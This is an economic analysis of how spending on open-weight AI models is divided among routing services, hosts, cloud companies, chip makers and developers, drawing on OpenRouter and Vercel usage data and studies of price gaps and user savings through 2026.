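People usually pay something to use an open-weight model, but often none of the money reaches the company that trained it. Part of the gain is money that users save, so it isn't revenue for anyone.

### Where a payment goes

Suppose a software company wants DeepSeek's V3 model to summarise its customers' emails. It buys access through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hundreds of models and passes each request to a company that hosts the chosen one. In November 2025 OpenRouter charged a 5.5% fee on credits, so $100 worth of use cost $105.50. OpenRouter kept the $5.50 and passed $100 to the host. The host has to pay for processors, perhaps by renting them from a cloud company that bought them from Nvidia. If the host spent, say, $70 on rent and the cloud company spent half of that on chips, Nvidia would get $35. DeepSeek gets nothing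 unless it is also the host.

DeepSeek has many competitors in hosting its own models. In autumn 2025, 16 hosts offered V3 on OpenRouter, according to Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Anthropic, Amazon and Google all sold Claude Sonnet 4 at identical prices, which suggests that Anthropic set them.

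Lambert (2026) reports in *How big is the open model economy today?* that Fireworks, a host, said it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customers' customised models alone. Lambert thinks Amazon and Microsoft probably do a lot of this work too, but has not seen them publish separate figures for open models. High volume doesn't guarantee high profit, because hosts of the same model sell nearly the same thing. When OpenRouter chooses a host for a request, it favours the cheaper ones by default. In November 2026 Hugging Face also began sending its users' requests through OpenRouter, which chooses among more than 80 hosts (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*).

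OpenRouter charges a percentage, so it earns less per token on cheap models. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that its income per token fell by about 60% as users moved to Chinese open models, while its total revenue grew to an annual rate of $140 million in July 2026. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported that August that the payments company Stripe had agreed to buy OpenRouter for about $8 billion. *AI: Nvidia Buys the 'Home Shelf' of Open AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed in September to pay roughly $13 billion for Hugging Face. Neither OpenRouter nor Hugging Face trains leading models. The buyers evidently expect to profit from being intermediaries between models and their users, though the purchase prices reflect that expectation rather than actual profit.

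### What revenue leaves out

Users can gain even as sellers' revenue falls. If a task is worth $10 to a company and the price falls from $6 to $1, the seller's revenue drops by $5 and the company's gain rises from $4 to $9. In the earlier example of complements, users gained most when nobody else earned anything. When a company runs an open model on its own processors, it buys no tokens, so its use of the model doesn't appear in a survey of spending on model access.

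Even when a company reports savings, it is hard to tell what produced them. In its report on open-source AI, Mozilla says Stripe cut its inference costs by 73% after moving to open models, according to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*. But Stripe used vLLM, a free program for running models efficiently, and needed only a third as many processors as before. It must already have been running models itself, so much of the saving probably came from better software rather than from avoiding a closed developer's fees.

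### Why open models earned so little in 2025

Nagle and Yue collected daily prices and usage on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and matched them with test scores. On average, closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and cost about a sixth as much.

Open models' small share of revenue follows from their share of tokens and their lower price. Out of every 100 tokens, customers bought 80 from closed models at 6 units each and 20 from open models at 1 unit each. They spent 480 units on closed models and 20 on open ones, so open models took 20 out of 500, or 4%.

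Even that 4% did not all go to developers. In the week of 14 September, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on DeepSeek's. The DeepSeek figure covers its models on every host, so DeepSeek itself received some unknown part of it.

Nagle and Yue then estimated what customers would have saved if they had chosen by price and test scores alone. For each week from June to August, they reassigned each closed model's usage to an open model that scored higher and cost less, if there was one. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, scored 75% on GPQA against 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00. Such switches would have cut spending on OpenRouter by 57% to 80%, with a middle estimate of 70.6%. The range reflects different ways of choosing when several open models qualified.

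They multiplied 70.6% by $35.1 billion, their estimate of the whole market for model access in 2025, to get savings of $24.8 billion. The market estimate is shaky because it assumes that spending in the second half of the year was three times the $8.6 billion implied for the first half by a survey from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. If spending had stayed level, the savings would be about $12 billion.

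The sample is also limited. OpenRouter handled between 0.3% and 1.1% of the market, depending on how the market is measured. Its customers have picked a service that makes it easy to try different models, so Nagle and Yue think other buyers may be passing up even more savings. That is plausible, but the data leave out large companies that run open models privately, as well as subscriptions to assistants such as ChatGPT, which brought in most of OpenAI's revenue.

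I would put more weight on a difficulty with the prices.

Nagle and Yue compare models only by their price per input token, but models differ in how many tokens they need for the same job. If an open model costs a sixth as much per token but uses three times as many, its user saves half the bill, not five sixths.

Openness would not account for all of the $24.8 billion saving, because some customers were using old closed models and could have saved money by switching to newer, better ones from the same developers. The saving would also be largely a transfer rather than new wealth, since every dollar saved would be a dollar less for sellers, mainly closed developers. Open models had already saved their users a much smaller amount. Nagle and Yue estimate that, without open models, those users would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year for the cheapest adequate closed models.

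### A third of the tokens, or two-thirds?

According to a Mozilla report, open models account for roughly a third of real-world use in 2026 but 4% of revenue. On those figures, customers buy twice as many closed tokens as open ones and spend 24 times as much on them, so a closed token costs about twelve times as much. But UC Today's account of the report gives a price gap of about six times.

The two shares probably come from different periods. The 4% matches Nagle and Yue's data from mid-2025, when open models processed about 20% of tokens. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* takes both of those figures from Mozilla's report. The one-third share matches a later study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which Shah (2025) covered in December 2025 in *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. Civic Tech Field Guide's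 *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* lists OpenRouter and the Linux Foundation, where Nagle also works, among Mozilla's sources.

The highest figure for OpenRouter is higher because it is newer. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) tracks the ten largest developers on the service and found that open models' share rose from 40% in March 2026 to 60% in mid-June. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, put it at 69.1% for one week that summer. That is a share of the tokens OpenRouter attributes to named models, not of all AI use. If closed tokens still cost six times as much as open ones, closed models would still have collected about 73% of the money that week.

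Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, runs a similar service and publishes data on both spending and usage. The June and July figures below come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

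| Period | Service | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Closed price as a multiple of open price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | OpenRouter | 21% | 4% | 6 |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% | 6 |
| August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |

By October the open share of tokens on Vercel had passed 70%, according to heise online (2026). In June and July Vercel counted tokens as open only when DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot or Z.ai ran its own models, so a Kimi model on another company's servers didn't count. The figures therefore understate how much people use open models, but they come closer to showing what the developers themselves collect.

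Token shares can also make adoption look broader than it is, because a few heavy users can change the total substantially. Software agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use large numbers of tokens, and a typical request to Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many as one to its predecessor. In June, only about one in eight of Vercel's business customers ran an open model in production.

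### Habit, switching costs or quality

Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63% to 88% less use than closed ones with similar prices and scores. They list possible reasons but can't separate their effects. Companies may have tuned their instructions to one model, or may want a supplier they can sue. Some managers choose a famous name because nobody will blame them for it. Others wrongly believe that using an open model exposes their data to competitors, or that a Chinese model running on local machines sends their data to China.

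Customers can switch models on Vercel by editing one line. OpenRouter's customers could do the same in 2025 and mostly stayed with closed models, so the effort of changing the connection can't explain much of why customers stay on these services' closed models. In July 2026, three in four of Vercel's larger teams moved at least a tenth of their usage to different models. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reports that half of the use of a typical model disappears within about six weeks. But many of those moves may be from one version of Claude or GPT to the next. Companies that buy directly from one developer and have built their products around it may also switch much less readily than customers of these services. The lock-in through experience that Xu and colleagues describe could still matter for them.

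Distrust of open models is harder to reconcile with their later growth on Vercel, where their share of tokens rose from under 10% in December 2025 to 56% the following August. Reputations rarely change that fast unless the product changes too.

Better models could explain the timing of July's rise in spending on open models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, both for long agent tasks. Vercel attributes the whole rise to these two developers. Their models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's, but buyers who had ignored cheaper open models were apparently willing to pay for the better quality.

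A small difference in reliability can justify a large difference in price. Suppose a task costs $0.20 with an open model and $1.20 with a closed one, and each mistake costs $50 in employee time to fix. The closed model recovers the extra dollar if it makes two fewer mistakes per hundred tasks. Public tests, which developers can train their models for, may easily fail to show a difference that small.

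Vercel's customers seem to make this calculation. Among coding agents, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens in July, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the money. The best model is unnecessary for much other work. Tunguz found that six models handled 80% of OpenRouter's volume in one week of August. They offered about 77% of the leading model's performance at a fortieth of Claude Fable 5's price.

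Quality that tests don't measure therefore looks like the largest part of the explanation, at least for customers of these services, but it doesn't account for everything. People who were still paying for GPT-4o-mini in summer 2025, when better and cheaper models of both kinds existed, probably hadn't looked for alternatives.

### Have closed developers had to cut their prices?

Open models could also save money for people who never use them, by forcing closed developers to charge less. *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) argues that open models can do this without winning market share. Average prices have fallen. American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 by September, according to data from the corporate-spending company Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). On Vercel, the average price fell by 13.6% in July, and *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for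 the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a further fall of 23.2% in August.

But the average price per token can fall without any seller cutting a price. If a customer who bought ten tokens at $6 each now buys five at $6 and five at $1, the average drops to $3.50 while both prices stay the same. This happened in July. Vercel calculated that the average would have been almost flat if customers had kept June's mix of models. In June, Vercel had found the price per token of leading closed models rising by about 12%. Anthropic's average price per token went from 3.4 times everyone else's in June to 4.4 times in July, partly because customers started using the expensive Fable 5.

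Closed developers seem to compete with open models mainly by selling small, cheap models alongside the expensive ones. OpenAI's average price per token fell by 42% in July because most of its new business went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. Google also sells cheap models under the Flash Lite name. These cheap models may well exist partly because of open competition, though closed developers would also want them to compete with each other.

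The longer-term evidence is also unclear. The price of GPT-4-level output fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens over three years, which Mozilla attributes largely to open models. But chips and software also improved greatly in those years, and the comparison can't separate their effects from that of open models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models' list prices, found that closed models cost 5.6 times as much as open ones, with no measurable change in the gap since 2023. The estimate of that change is so uncertain that the gap could have been doing anything from shrinking by 23% a year to growing by 86% a year.

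Users have clearly saved money by moving work to cheaper models. No one has shown that open models have lowered the prices of the best closed models, and those prices rose in June.

A small number of companies probably get most of the savings, because they do most of the spending. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get from that group. In October, the typical company in the top 1% spent $10,200 per employee on AI, while the median company spent $16.32. A 70% cut in that spending would save the typical top-1% company about $7,100 per employee a month and the median company about $11.

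Closed developers can lose market share and still collect more money. The four largest developers' share of spending on Vercel fell from 95% in June to 89% in July, but total spending rose by 37%, so they collected about 28% more.

### Making hosts pay

An open-weight developer can collect part of a host's income by writing a fee into the licence. Earlier licences mostly set conditions for large companies without charging a fee. Meta's licence for Llama 2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which kept the model from Meta's largest rivals. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. The newer licences for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and MiniMax's M3 require large hosts to pay.

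Users would probably end up paying most of such a fee. Suppose running a model costs every host $1 per million tokens, competition keeps the price near that cost, and the developer asks for 10% of revenue. Hosts must then charge about $1.11 to break even, and the developer gets $0.11. The fee can't be much larger than the value of the model's advantage over free alternatives, because customers can move to GLM-5.2, which anyone may host without paying a fee. If small hosts are exempt, they can undercut the large ones, unless their running costs are higher.

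A developer that runs its own model keeps the full price customers pay, and some developers now earn noticeable amounts this way. Moonshot's share of spending on Vercel quadrupled in July to 2.3%. Developers that use open models to sell something else, as Alibaba does with its cloud service, may gain more than these figures show.

### Nvidia after DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell by 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many investors concluded that AI would need far fewer chips than they had expected.

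Demand for chips depends on how much computation each answer takes and how many answers people want. If a new method cuts the computation per answer by nine tenths, chip sales fall unless people ask for at least ten times as many answers. The investors who sold were worried about the drop in computation per answer. The argument about complements depends on cheaper models attracting more use.

Nvidia's revenue rose from $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended that January to $96 billion in the quarter it reported in August 2026. Investors who sold because they expected demand to collapse were wrong. DeepSeek may not have caused any of the growth, since closed developers and the hyperscalers were expanding at the same time, and chip sales might have grown as fast without R1. Open weights probably had little to do with the fall in Nvidia's share price, because a closed model that seemed to cost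 $5.6 million to train would have frightened the same investors.

### Gains and losses by layer

No data set tracks spending all the way from users to chip makers, so some of the results below rest more on economic reasoning about each layer than on its financial accounts.

| Layer | Likely result | Measured or estimated from data | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and application builders | Gain | American businesses' average price per token fell 41% from March to September 2026 | How much of the fall is due to open weights, and what self-hosting saves |
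| Routing services | Gain | OpenRouter's revenue reached an annual rate of about $140 million, while its income per token fell | Whether large buyers will recover what they paid |
| Hosts | Gain in volume | Fireworks processes over 40 trillion tokens a day on customised models | Thin profits where many hosts run the same model |
| Cloud companies | Gain | No separate figures for open models | Extra rent from hosts and from companies that run open models |
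| Chip makers | Gain | Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $39.3 billion to $96 billion | The part of the rise that open models caused |
| Open-weight developers | Mixed | Four of them took 8.6% of spending on Vercel in July 2026 | Income from licences, and extra sales of other products |
| Closed developers | Lose share but still grow | The four largest fell from 95% to 89% of spending on Vercel in a month, as the total rose 37% | Sales and higher prices they would have had without open models |
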